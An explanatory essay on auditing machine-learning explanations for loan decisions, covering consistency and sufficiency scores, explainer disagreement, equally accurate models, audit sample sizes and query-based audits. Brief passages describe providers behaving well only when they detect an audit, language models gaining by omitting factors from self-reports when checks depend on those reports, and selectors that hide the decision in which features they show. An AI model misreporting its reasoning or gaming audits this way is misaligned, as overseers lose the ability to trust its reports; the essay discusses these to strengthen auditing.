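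Generalists and particularists also differ over what someone owes when they judge two similar cases differently. Dancy suggests that a generalist might demand a principle that separates the cases, while a particularist might settle for some reason. Others would require only that a relevant difference exists, even if nobody can name it, but this is of little use to an auditor, who can't check it. The lender meets the particularist's standard when it cites D's ten years in one job, but the auditor would need a principle to work out what should happen to the next applicant with a high ratio and a long job record.

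Before looking for conflicts, it also helps to know whether a rationale justifies a decision or explains it, a distinction Vayrynen draws between reasons for an action. Schauer notes that judges' opinions often justify, giving legal support for a result that the judge may have reached in some other way. A letter from the lender usually does both. A LIME explanation is only a claim about what influenced the model, and running LIME doesn't commit anyone to anything. If two such claims conflict, at least one is false or incomplete, and an auditor can measure this.

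### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues express this idea as two probabilities. As before, f(x) is the system's output on input x and e(x) is its explanation. They draw a second input x′ at random from the inputs that arise in practice.

- **Local consistency** at x is the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x).
- **Local sufficiency** at x is the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′.

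Consistency compares a person with everyone who received the same explanation, while sufficiency compares them with everyone the explanation fits, including people who received a different one. Global consistency and global sufficiency are the averages of these two measures over all inputs.

Suppose the ten applicants are the whole population. Two of them, A and B, received the rationale "because the debt ratio is above 40%", and the lender declined both, so the local consistency of A's rationale is 2/2, or 1. Four applicants have debt ratios above 40%. The lender declined A, B and C but approved D, so the local sufficiency of A's rationale is 3/4. The other six applicants have ratios of 40% or less and do not affect either score.

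Consistency misses the conflict between A and D because the lender gave D a different rationale. A lender could therefore reach perfect consistency by wording every rationale differently, since each applicant would then be the only member of their group. Sufficiency is closer to Schauer's idea because it checks a reason against every case within its scope. But sufficiency is stricter in one way, because it counts D as a failure even if the exception was a good one, whereas Schauer would let the lender explain D's approval.

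Dasgupta and colleagues show that global consistency is exactly the accuracy of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses the decision at random, in proportion to how often each decision goes with that explanation. Someone who always picks the most common decision for that explanation would do better, but would still make at least half as many errors as the random guesser. If the lender declines 90% of the applicants who receive a certain rationale, the random guesser is right 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and someone who always guesses "declined" is right 90% of the time.

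Both scores depend on who applies, so a score from last year's applicants may not hold for this year's. Suppose that next month ten people with high ratios apply, and the lender approves only the five who have ten years in one job. The sufficiency of A's rationale falls from 3/4 to 1/2 for that month, although the model has not changed. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this on Adult, a collection of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They split the records into two populations, one with more high earners. Anchors, the if-then explainer, had the highest consistency in one population (0.934), and a rounded version of SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885).

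A high score also doesn't make a rationale sensible. For one 38-year-old farm worker in the Adult data, the researchers generated two anchors with different precision settings:

| | Looser anchor | Stricter anchor |
|---|---|---|
| People who received it | 2,364 | 53 |
| People it fits | 7,438 | 1,690 |
| Of those, predicted to earn $50,000 or less | 7,049 | 1,655 |
| Local consistency | 1.0 | 1.0 |
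| Local sufficiency | 0.95 | 0.98 |

One of the stricter anchor's three conditions is that the record's "fnlwgt" is at most 116,736. "Fnlwgt" is a statistical weight, roughly the number of people in the population that the record represents. It may help describe the model's behaviour, but hardly anyone would accept it as the reason for a person's income.

### SHAP, LIME and unstated scope

SHAP is perfectly consistent because its contributions and the average prediction must add up to the model's output. Two applicants with exactly the same contributions therefore have the same predicted risk, and so the same decision. This consistency depends only on the total, so it would hold even if SHAP had assigned the debt ratio points that belonged to job history, provided the sum was right.

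LIME has no such constraint, and Dasgupta and colleagues give a counterexample. Their model takes two features and outputs 1 if both have the same sign, so the points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different outputs. But LIME gives them the same explanation, with an importance of 0.44 for the second feature and none for the first.

This happens because LIME uses only the neighbourhood of each point and explains whichever output that point received. Near the first point, the first feature is always positive, so a positive second feature leads to the output "same sign". The first feature is always negative near the other point, where a positive second feature leads to "different sign". The second feature supports the output in both places, and the first never varies enough to change it. LIME therefore gives the first feature no importance in either explanation, even though it is the only difference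 between the two points.

Sufficiency is harder to apply to LIME and SHAP, because neither specifies which cases its explanations cover. "The debt ratio added 30 points" might apply to everyone with A's ratio, to everyone with a similar file, or to A alone, and each reading produces a different comparison group. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore analyse only the consistency of the two methods. An auditor could choose a scope, but would then be testing a claim that isn't in the explanation.

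Some other rationales imply a scope. If the closest file that would have changed A's result has a debt ratio of 38%, then every file closer to A's must get the same decision as A. An auditor can check this once someone has defined "closer."

### When do two rationales count as the same?

To measure consistency, an auditor groups identical rationales, so the result depends on what the auditor counts as identical. The lender declined C "because of a short job history" and approved D "because of ten years in one job". As written, these are different rationales, and each has a consistency of 1. If the auditor records only the factor, both become "length of employment". C and D then share a rationale but have opposite decisions, so its consistency is 1/2, even though the lender's behaviour hasn't changed.

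Numbers make the problem worse, because two SHAP explanations rarely match to the last decimal place. Dasgupta and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on six datasets and tried several ways of simplifying the SHAP values. One, which they call "1-FP", keeps a single decimal place. Another keeps only the plus or minus sign of each value. They then estimated consistency, along with uniqueness, the share of inputs whose explanation no other input in the sample received:

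| What remains of the SHAP values | Adult: consistency | Adult: uniqueness | Chess: consistency | Chess: uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full values | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Two decimal places | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| One decimal place (1-FP) | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Signs only | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The estimates in the first row are low even though SHAP with full values is perfectly consistent by construction. The estimator gives a score of zero to any explanation that appears only once, and almost nobody shared an explanation with anyone else. When the values are rounded to one decimal place, most people in the Adult data share an explanation with someone, and the estimate rises to 0.95. The same rounding did not change the estimate for Chess, a set of endgame positions with 17 possible outcomes, because every position still had its own explanation.

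Rounding also removes SHAP's guarantee. Adult has 14 features, and two values that round to the same decimal can differ by almost 0.1. Two people with identical rounded explanations could therefore have model scores that differ by almost 1.4, which may put them on opposite sides of the cutoff. On Chess, when only the signs were kept, nearly every position shared its explanation with another. Positions with the same explanation had the same output only about a third of the time, so the low score reflects disagreement within the groups rather than a lack of matches.

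If an auditor simplifies too much, everyone gets the same rationale and the score becomes meaningless. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so an explainer that gave everyone the same rationale would score above 0.6 on a reasonably accurate model. Against that baseline, 0.95 is a good result, but less impressive than a rise from 0.02 suggests. LIME's score also looks weaker. With one decimal place, it reached 0.77 on Adult with a uniqueness of 0.0, which is not much better than no explanation.

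Dasgupta and colleagues recommend trying several simplifications, because the best one depends on the dataset and the explainer. This is reasonable for research, but in an audit it would let a lender pick whichever simplification gave it the highest score. The auditor should choose the simplification before seeing any results and, for comparison, report the score of a single rationale used for every input.

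### Small changes to the input

Two rationales can also conflict because nearly identical inputs get very different explanations. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a measure of this in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018). It compares an input x with its neighbours x′ and takes the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

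Suppose that A's debt ratio rises from 41% to 42% and its contribution to the refusal falls from 30 points to 29. The contribution has changed by 1 point for a 1-percentage-point change in the debt ratio, which gives a ratio of 1. If the contribution had fallen to 5 points, the ratio would be 25, and A could reasonably doubt the first explanation.

A large value can reflect a real jump in the model's output rather than a flaw in the explainer. If the lender has a hard limit at 40%, applicants at 39.9% and 40.1% should receive different explanations, and an explainer that gave them similar ones would mislead both. The measure is more informative where the model's output barely changes.

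*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studies a situation close to that one. Its experiments kept the classifier fixed and sorted one continuous feature into bins, as a bank might replace exact incomes with income bands. The predicted class changed for only 0.8–5.8% of instances, depending on the condition. But for 45–94% of instances, the SHAP values changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the features hardly changed, with a median rank correlation above 0.979 and the same top three throughout.

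So an auditor would find widespread conflict when comparing the size of each contribution, but almost none when comparing the order of the features. The order matters more for a refusal letter that names the main reasons. The size matters more if the lender tells applicants how many points they lost for each factor.

LIME's explanations changed less than SHAP's under binning, but they were 2.5–4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs of the same calculation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable than LIME. An auditor should therefore run LIME several times on one file before treating a difference between two files as meaningful.

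### Different explainers, the same decision

Rationales for a single decision can conflict too. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation tools at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted toward the denial in one explanation and against it in another. The data scientist said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second.

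Almost all of them, 24 of 25, thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came out on top, in what order, and in which direction each one counted. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six scores. Suppose that two explainers list the top three features behind A's refusal, with a plus for features that counted toward it:

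| Rank | First explainer | Second explainer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | debt ratio (+) | debt ratio (+) |
| 2 | job history (+) | savings (+) |
| 3 | savings (−) | job history (+) |

Feature agreement, the share of top features that appear on both lists, is 3/3. Sign agreement also requires the same direction and is 2/3, because the explainers give savings opposite directions. Rank agreement requires the same position and is 1/3, since only the debt ratio matches. Signed rank agreement requires both the same direction and the same position, and is also 1/3. The other two scores compare the order of features the user selects. For these three features, pairwise rank agreement is 2/3, because two of the three pairs are in the same order on both lists, and the rank correlation is 0.5. The same two explanations can therefore agree fully or mostly conflict, depending on the score.

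Krishna and colleagues ran six explainers on several kinds of model. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS, which has seven. On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, but two methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. So a long list of fine-grained features probably makes conflict more likely, whatever the explainer.

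*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a more recent credit study, found a milder version of the same problem. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across the dataset, but the rank correlation among those eight was only 0.43, too low to rule out chance with so few features. LIME's most important feature, owning a home outright, was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. A lender that had to name one principal reason could therefore give a different one depending on whether it used SHAP or LIME.

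Sarpong and Commey argue that much of this disagreement is uninformative because the methods measure different things. One method may compare an applicant with the average applicant, and another with a slightly altered copy of the same file. Both can be right, just as a day can be warm for January but cold for the year. They advise first checking that the methods use the same model output, features and baseline.

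That is a good defence of the methods, but it doesn't help people who have to choose between them. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A lender can choose the reason it gives by choosing the baseline, so an auditor needs to know the settings as well as the explanations.

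Another response is to train the model so that the explainers agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets a developer adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This would keep a lender from sending out contradictory reasons. But agreement between explainers then loses much of its value as evidence, since the developer trained the model to produce it.

### Equally accurate models

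Even a perfect explainer would leave one kind of conflict, because very different models can be about equally accurate on the same task. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all models whose loss, a measure of error, is within a relative tolerance ε of the best. If the best model has a loss of 0.100 and ε is 5%, every model with a loss up to 0.105 belongs to the set. In practice, researchers have to estimate the loss on data not used in training, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes.

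Suppose D has ten years in one job and large savings, while A, B and C have neither. One model declines applicants with high debt ratios unless they have a long job record, and another declines them unless they have large savings. Both make the same four decisions, but the true reason for D's approval is the job record in one model and the savings in the other. Which model the lender chose may have depended on the random starting point of a training run.

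The differences between real models can be large. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical accuracy gave the same feature opposite signs, with no test to predict when this would happen. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, however, found that different models trained on the same credit data mostly agreed about which features mattered, with the disagreement concentrated in rare categories. The standard deviation of a feature's importance across models was 83% of its mean for loans to fund a business venture and 70% for a previous default on file. This disagreement matters for applicants with a past default, who may need the explanation more than most.

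Some tests of explanation quality would not detect such differences. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes two simple models that make mostly the same predictions but give their two features different relative importance. A score that checks only the order of the features can favour the same explanation for both models, because it ignores how much each feature matters.

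Fixing the vocabulary in advance can reduce the problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes models that must express every output through a library of concepts chosen before training, with a single method for calculating each concept's contribution. Explanations from two training runs are then easier to compare because they draw on the same concepts. The runs still produce different parameters, so their explanations can differ on how much a concept mattered.

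For an auditor who examines one model, none of this is a conflict between two decisions, because the reason for D's approval can be true of the lender's model even if the reason would be different under another model. A conflict arises when the lender replaces its model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also cites a finding that advice based on one model can fail under an equally good alternative. If the lender tells A that a ratio of 38% would have led to approval, A might spend a year paying off debt to reach it, and a new, equally accurate model might then refuse the application because of a short job history.

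## How many decisions must an auditor see?

An auditor may need a few hundred decisions to check a system's rationales, or more than anyone could collect, depending mostly on how many applicants each rationale covers and whether the auditor can choose which files to submit. Consistency and sufficiency are probabilities over everyone who might apply, so an auditor with a sample of past decisions can only estimate them.

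### Estimating consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues use one method for both scores. For each decision in the sample, the auditor looks up the other decisions that its rationale covers and works out what share of them had the same output. The estimate is the average of these shares over all n decisions:

M̂ = (1/n) Σ (Sᵢ − 1) / (Nᵢ − 1)

Nᵢ is the number of sampled decisions that decision i's rationale covers, and Sᵢ is the number of those with the same output as decision i. Subtracting 1 excludes decision i itself. For consistency, a rationale covers only the decisions that received it, while for sufficiency it covers every decision it fits. If decision i's rationale covers no other decision in the sample, decision i counts as zero.

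The zeros greatly lower the estimate. Among the four applicants with high debt ratios, A and B share a rationale and the lender declined both, so each counts as 1. C and D each have a rationale that nobody else received, so each counts as 0. The estimated consistency is 2/4, although the lender never gave the same rationale for two different decisions.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove a limit on the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true score:

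error ≤ 4/n + (Σ p(π) e^(−(n−1)q(π)))²

Here π is a rationale, p(π) is the share of applicants who receive it, and q(π) is the share it covers. The term 4/n comes from random sampling and shrinks quickly for any system. The squared term comes from rationales too rare to appear twice in the sample, and it always lowers the estimate.

It follows that the error is at most ε if n is at least the number of distinct rationales times (12/ε) ln(3/ε). With 2,048 rationales and ε = 0.01, which means a typical error of about 0.1, this is 14 million decisions. Applying the error bound directly shows that fewer than 8,000 are enough, however unevenly the lender uses its 2,048 rationales. By either calculation, auditing a system with ten times as many rationales takes about ten times as many decisions.

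In one experiment, the researchers trained six decision trees on the Adult census data, with 64 to 2,048 leaves, and used the path to each leaf as the rationale. Because each path was the tree's actual decision process, true consistency and sufficiency were both 1. Very few records were enough for an accurate estimate with the smallest tree, but with the largest, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 records. The theory predicts a similar value, with an expected estimate of 0.88 after 4,300 records if all 2,048 leaves are equally common.

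### When no rationale repeats

The same researchers also trained a linear model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and compared four ways of highlighting words as the explanation. They estimated the scores on five samples of 1,000 reviews:

| What the explainer highlights | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
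| The words in an anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Highlighting all the words has a true score of 1 on both measures, because this model always gives the same output for reviews with the same words. But no two reviews in a sample had the same words, so every review scored zero.

The estimate of 0.37 for the first word can't be right either. If a share p of the reviews with a given explanation are positive, two of them drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1−p)², which is never below 0.5. So the true consistency of any explainer for a two-output system is at least 0.5. If an auditor calculates 0.37 for a lender that only approves or declines, the sample is too small to show much about the rationales.

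No better estimator could solve this problem in general. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this using a model with two equally likely outputs on an infinite set of inputs. A faithful explainer gives every input its own explanation, so its consistency and sufficiency are both 1. An unfaithful explainer pairs inputs that have opposite outputs and gives each pair a single shared explanation, so it scores 0.5 on both measures. A finite random sample has zero probability of containing both members of any pair, so the auditor sees only unique explanations in either case and cannot tell the two explainers apart.

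Real lenders have a finite number of possible applicants, but this may not help an auditor much. If an unfaithful explainer paired up a million applicants in this way, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 39% chance of including a complete pair.

The proof assumes that an explanation applies only to the inputs that received it. A rationale with a wider scope is easier to check, even if only one person received it. The farm worker's stricter anchor, for example, fits more than thirty times as many people as received it. In the error bound, q(π) can be large even when p(π) is tiny. A lender whose letters never repeat could therefore still pass an audit of sufficiency if each letter specified who else it covers. A paragraph written for one applicant, with no stated scope, is close to the hardest case to audit.

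### Explanations that cover a region

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define an explanation of the output at x as a region Rₓ that contains x, together with a simple classifier gₓ that should match the model f inside that region. Their approach does not require identical explanations. For an anchor, the region is a box and the classifier gives the same output everywhere in it. Explanations that use the model's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest, amount to a small ball around x with a linear classifier inside it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg interpret LIME similarly.

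They then define three quantities:

- **Local loss** is the share of cases in the region for which the simple classifier gives a different output from the model. For a rationale with a single output, such as A's, this is 1 minus its sufficiency, or 1/4.
- **Explainability loss** is the share of all inputs whose local loss is at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses. If γ is 0.2, A's explanation counts as a bad one.
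- **Locality**, written λ, is the smallest share of the data that falls inside the region of any one explanation.

The threshold is there because an average would hide the difference between a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones.

Local loss is easy to reduce by shrinking the region an explanation covers. An explanation that covers only A has zero local loss but is useless, even to A. Less extreme cases are common. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that linear explanations mostly became more accurate as they became more local. The exception was COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, where the model had little local structure for any explainer to capture.

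### The audit and its cost

The auditor has only a random sample of decisions with their explanations, and splits it into two groups, one whose explanations will be checked and one to check them against. For each explanation in the first group, the auditor finds the decisions in the second group that fall in its region. If there are enough of them, the auditor calculates the share on which the explanation's simple classifier disagrees with the model, and marks the explanation as bad if that share exceeds γ. If there are too few, the auditor skips the explanation. The auditor then estimates the explainability loss as the share of bad explanations among those that could be checked.

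Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish explanations that are wrong less than 10% of the time from those that are wrong more than 30% of the time. The auditor also wants the final share to be accurate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The formulas then require checking about 33,000 explanations, each against about 520 other decisions in its region. If the smallest region contains 1% of applicants, a comparison group of 52,000 would include 520 from that region on average. If it contains one applicant in a million, the comparison group must have 520 million people. The full proof requires several times more, so that nearly every region, not just the average one, has enough decisions.

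In general, the sample size that is enough for this audit is

Õ(1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²))

where ε₁ is the margin around the threshold, as a fraction of γ, and ε₂ is the permitted error in the final share. The tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Halving the locality roughly doubles the number of decisions once the second term dominates.

A cleverer auditor could not do much better in the worst case. For any auditing method and almost any distribution of data, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that there is a model and an explainer with locality λ for which the method fails at least a third of the time if the sample is no larger than

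c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. As ε shrinks, the exponent approaches 1, so this limit also grows roughly as 1/λ. The proof requires both tolerances to be below 1/48 and γ below 1/3.

Combining weak evidence from many regions does not solve this problem, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the auditor sees only one other decision in each region, and 20% of these decisions contradict the explanation. Every explanation might be wrong 20% of the time, or half might always be right and the other half wrong 40% of the time. With a threshold of 30%, the explainability loss is zero in the first case and one half in the second, but the auditor's data look the same. Seeing two decisions per region would reveal the difference, because both decisions would contradict the explanation in 4% of regions in the first case and 8% in the second.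 The proof uses harder examples, in which even several decisions per region contain no information about which case is true.

These results are worst-case in another way, because locality depends on the smallest region. One very narrow explanation can make the guarantee useless even if all the others cover thousands of people. An auditor could skip the narrow one and still learn about the rest, which is reasonable if the lender is honest. But a dishonest lender could give narrow explanations to the applicants it treated unfairly, so the auditor should report how many explanations were too narrow to check.

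### The three spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use a geometric example as part of their answer to how small the regions of real explanations are. The data lie on three concentric spheres, one just inside another, in d-dimensional space. The model outputs +1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one. The task is to explain the output at a point on the outer sphere with a ball and a linear classifier, which divides the ball with a flat cut.

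A large ball contains big curved pieces of the spheres, and no flat cut can separate the layers. The pieces in a small ball are nearly flat, but in a space with many dimensions the ball contains almost none of the data. By the theorem, either the explanation is wrong for at least 1/6 of the data in its region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data.

With 5 dimensions, the smallest number the proof covers, that limit is 1 in 81. With 10 dimensions it is about 1 in 20,000. With 20 it is about 1 in a billion, so an auditor would have to collect around a billion decisions to expect even one other in the region.

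This figure is only illustrative. The lower bound on sample size applies to boxes with a constant output, while the spheres example uses balls with linear classifiers, so substituting 3^(1−d) for λ does not give a proven bound. The example is also contrived. At 20 dimensions, the gap between the inner and middle spheres is less than two trillionths of their radius, and loan applications are unlikely to be arranged like that.

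For real data, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg judge locality from how image explanations look and do not measure it. They argue that a map of the important pixels in one photograph is so specific to it that the implied classifier would hardly work on any other natural photograph. That seems right for images. They accept that anchors can be auditable on tables with few features, and most credit scorecards are such tables. The farm worker's stricter anchor fits roughly a tenth of the Adult test records, far more than one in a billion.

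### Later results on anchors and SHAP

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) explains more precisely what makes anchors hard to audit. In its setting, every input has a neighbourhood, and the task is to estimate the average output in each neighbourhood from a random sample. For a loan applicant, this average could be the share of approvals among everyone the applicant's anchor covers. The paper calls a set of inputs independent if none lies in another's neighbourhood.

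The number of decisions an auditor must see grows as (α₁ + α₂)/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted average squared error. Here α₁ is the size of the largest independent set on which the possible models can produce every combination of outputs, and α₂ is the size of the largest independent set in which every input has a neighbour with the opposite output.

The number of distinct explanations matters less than how much they overlap. If every anchor covered all applicants, the auditor would only need to estimate the overall approval rate, and a small sample would be enough however complex the model was. With thousands of separate small anchors, the auditor needs a large sample. Bressan and colleagues present this as further support for Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's negative result, and leave explanations with linear classifiers to future work.

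Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think access to the model may be the only way forward, though they do not analyse auditors who have it. But Bressan and colleagues show that even an auditor who knows the model completely can still need a large sample. An anchor's score depends on who applies, and an auditor who can calculate the output for any file still doesn't know how common each kind of file is.

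In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) include SHAP, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg left out, by asking a different question. They assume the explanation is exactly correct and ask whether it rules out any combination of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. If it does not, they call the explanation uninformative.

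SHAP is uninformative if the auditor knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. A's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for files that share at least one exact feature value with A's. A deep enough tree can put each of a thousand other applicants in a separate tiny region and give them any outputs without changing A's SHAP values. The result holds for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more does not help. But if the auditor knows that the tree has a depth of at most K, it can have no more than 2^K different outputs, and SHAP values rule out some combinations of outputs.

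Anchors follow the same pattern unless they are right 100% of the time, so the standard for being informative is strict. An anchor that is right for 95% of the applicants it covers is uninformative for unlimited trees, because the exceptions could happen to include everyone in the auditor's sample. Yet it would help anyone who had to guess the decision for a random applicant it covers. Günther and colleagues leave a version with probabilities to future research. They are still right that a lender should publish a limit on its model's complexity along with the explanations, because the explanations then support conclusions about other applicants.

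### What an auditor gains by choosing the queries

All the sample sizes so far are for auditors who cannot choose which decisions they see. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) lets the auditor submit any file and receive an output and an explanation. It also asks a different question, whether the model is sensitive to a certain feature, such as an applicant's age. The model is sensitive to age if changing only the age can change the decision. The auditor trusts the explanations and uses them to find this out.

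The simplest test does not use the explanations. The auditor submits pairs of files that differ only in age and looks for a pair with different decisions. If 1% of all such pairs have different decisions, about 300 random pairs give a 95% chance of finding one.

If a model is linear and its rationales are counterfactual explanations, one query is enough to tell whether the model uses a feature such as age. A linear model gives each feature a weight and approves everyone whose weighted total reaches a cutoff. The counterfactual explanation for a declined application is the closest application that the model would approve, and it changes each feature in proportion to that feature's weight. If it has a different debt ratio and job history but the same age, then the weight of age is zero, and age does not affect any of the model's decisions.

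This depends on knowing that the model is linear and getting the closest file. Günther and colleagues point out that practical tools search for a close file but don't guarantee that it is the closest. Many lenders also use boosted trees, for which one counterfactual proves much less.

Anchors help less reliably. An anchor gives the auditor a box of files that all have the same output, so the auditor can make up files from the box and use them to work out the model's weights without querying the model about them. In the worst case, the anchor covers only files whose output the auditor could already infer, and the number of queries grows with the number of features as it would without explanations. With more typical anchors on the Adult data, Yadav and colleagues estimated the weights more accurately with fewer than half as many queries.

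For decision trees, the explanation is the path to the leaf. The auditor checks whether the feature appears in the path and, if not, changes another value to reach a different branch. In the worst case this means exploring the whole tree. Yadav and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on each of several trees and compared it with random pairs. These are the averages for the deepest trees:

| Dataset and feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
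|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit card default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The path method needs far fewer decisions than random testing, but some of the difference in the table may arise because the two methods test slightly different things. The path method stops as soon as sex appears in a path, while random testing continues until changing the sex changes the output. These can differ because a tree can split on sex and still give the same output on both sides.

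### Checking explanations from a provider who may lie

Yadav and colleagues' main results assume that the provider tells the truth. They note that if a lender answered every query with outputs and explanations from a different model, no auditor could detect it from the answers alone. They suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries instead.

If the outputs are genuine and only the explanations may be false, the auditor can check an anchor by submitting files from inside its box. About 740 files are enough to estimate the anchor's accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the box. An auditor who had to wait for such files to turn up in a random sample would need roughly 7,000 decisions for an anchor that covers a tenth of applicants, and 740 million for one that covers one in a million. Choosing the queries removes the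 main obstacle that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg identified, at least for checking one explanation at a time. The auditor still has to know what realistic files in the box look like, and Bressan and colleagues showed that this information about the population is hard to obtain.

If the auditor only wants to know whether the model is sensitive to age, checking anchors first is not worthwhile. The number of files needed to verify an anchor to within Δ grows as 1/Δ², while the number needed to detect, by random testing, an effect that appears in a share Δ of pairs grows only as 1/Δ. Yadav and colleagues recommend ignoring the explanations if the provider is likely to lie.

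Even an auditor who chooses the queries may need a very large number of them. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) shows this for policies, which are rules for choosing actions in different situations. If there are M possible policies and each query can single out at most b of them, identifying the right one with probability 1 − δ takes at least ((1 − δ)M − 1)/b queries. With a million possible policies, b = 1 and a 95% chance of success, that is about 950,000 queries. A lender could create the same difficulty by applying a special rule to one rare combination of facts, because only a query containing that combination would reveal the rule.

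A dishonest provider might also recognise an audit and behave well while it lasts. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) addresses this with private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up a record without revealing which one. This hides the auditor's queries from the provider, so the provider can't tailor its answers to them.

How an auditor chooses what to check also affects which reasons a system gives. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers language models that report how much each factor influenced an answer, when the auditor can test only some of those factors. If the choice of tests depends on the report, a model can benefit from leaving a factor out. Reserving a small share of the tests for factors chosen without looking at the report removes this advantage without adding tests.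 Experiments with five language models on four benchmarks supported this, although the models responded reliably only when their instructions explained how the checking worked. In the loan example, the auditor would reserve some tests for facts that no letter mentions, such as age.

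## What do explanations leave out when a model learns which features to show?

When a model learns which features to show, its explanations can leave out the fact about an applicant that determines which reasons apply. In the worst case, they leave out everything relevant to the decision. Training a model to be accurate and to keep its explanations short can cause this even if nobody intends it.

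### How a model learns to select features

Instancewise feature selection uses two neural networks. The selector chooses which features to show for each input, and the predictor makes the decision from those features, with a placeholder such as zero replacing the rest. For applicant A, the selector might process the whole file but pass on only the debt ratio, and the predictor might decline the application based on that ratio. The explanation is the list of features that the predictor received.

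The training data contain the correct outputs but not the correct features. The developer trains both networks together to maximise the average of

log q(y | x_S) − λ|S|

Here S is the set of features that the selector picks for input x, and x_S is the input with all other features hidden. q(y | x_S) is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct output y. |S| is the number of selected features, and λ is the penalty for each one. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the two best-known early methods, L2X and INVASE, both fit this objective.

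L2X, from 2018, selects a fixed number of features, while INVASE, which followed within a year, applies a penalty of λ for each feature it selects. Picking a feature is a yes-or-no choice, so a tiny change in the selector's weights usually doesn't change the result, and ordinary training has no gradient to follow. To get around this, L2X uses a smooth approximation of the choice, while INVASE tries random selections and reinforces the ones that lead to good predictions, which is much slower. With 10,000 training examples, Ellinson and colleagues measured 3 seconds for L2X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

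Today researchers mostly use L2X and INVASE as baselines for newer methods. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, describe LIME and SHAP as the most popular explanation tools, but they and others still develop selector-predictor pairs for text and images. Their appeal is that the explanation seems true by construction. SHAP estimates what influenced a finished model, while the predictor in these pairs receives only the selected features. Dai and Goebel call this a guarantee that the selected features are the ones used for the prediction. The guarantee covers the predictor but not the selector, which has processed the whole input.

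### When the choice of feature carries the answer

The selector can make the decision itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of features. Researchers call this encoding. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give the example of a system that distinguishes pneumonia from a common cold. If pneumonia is likely, the selector shows the patient's height, and otherwise it shows their hair colour. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but the predictor can learn that being shown a height means pneumonia. It will then be as accurate as a model that receives the full medical record.

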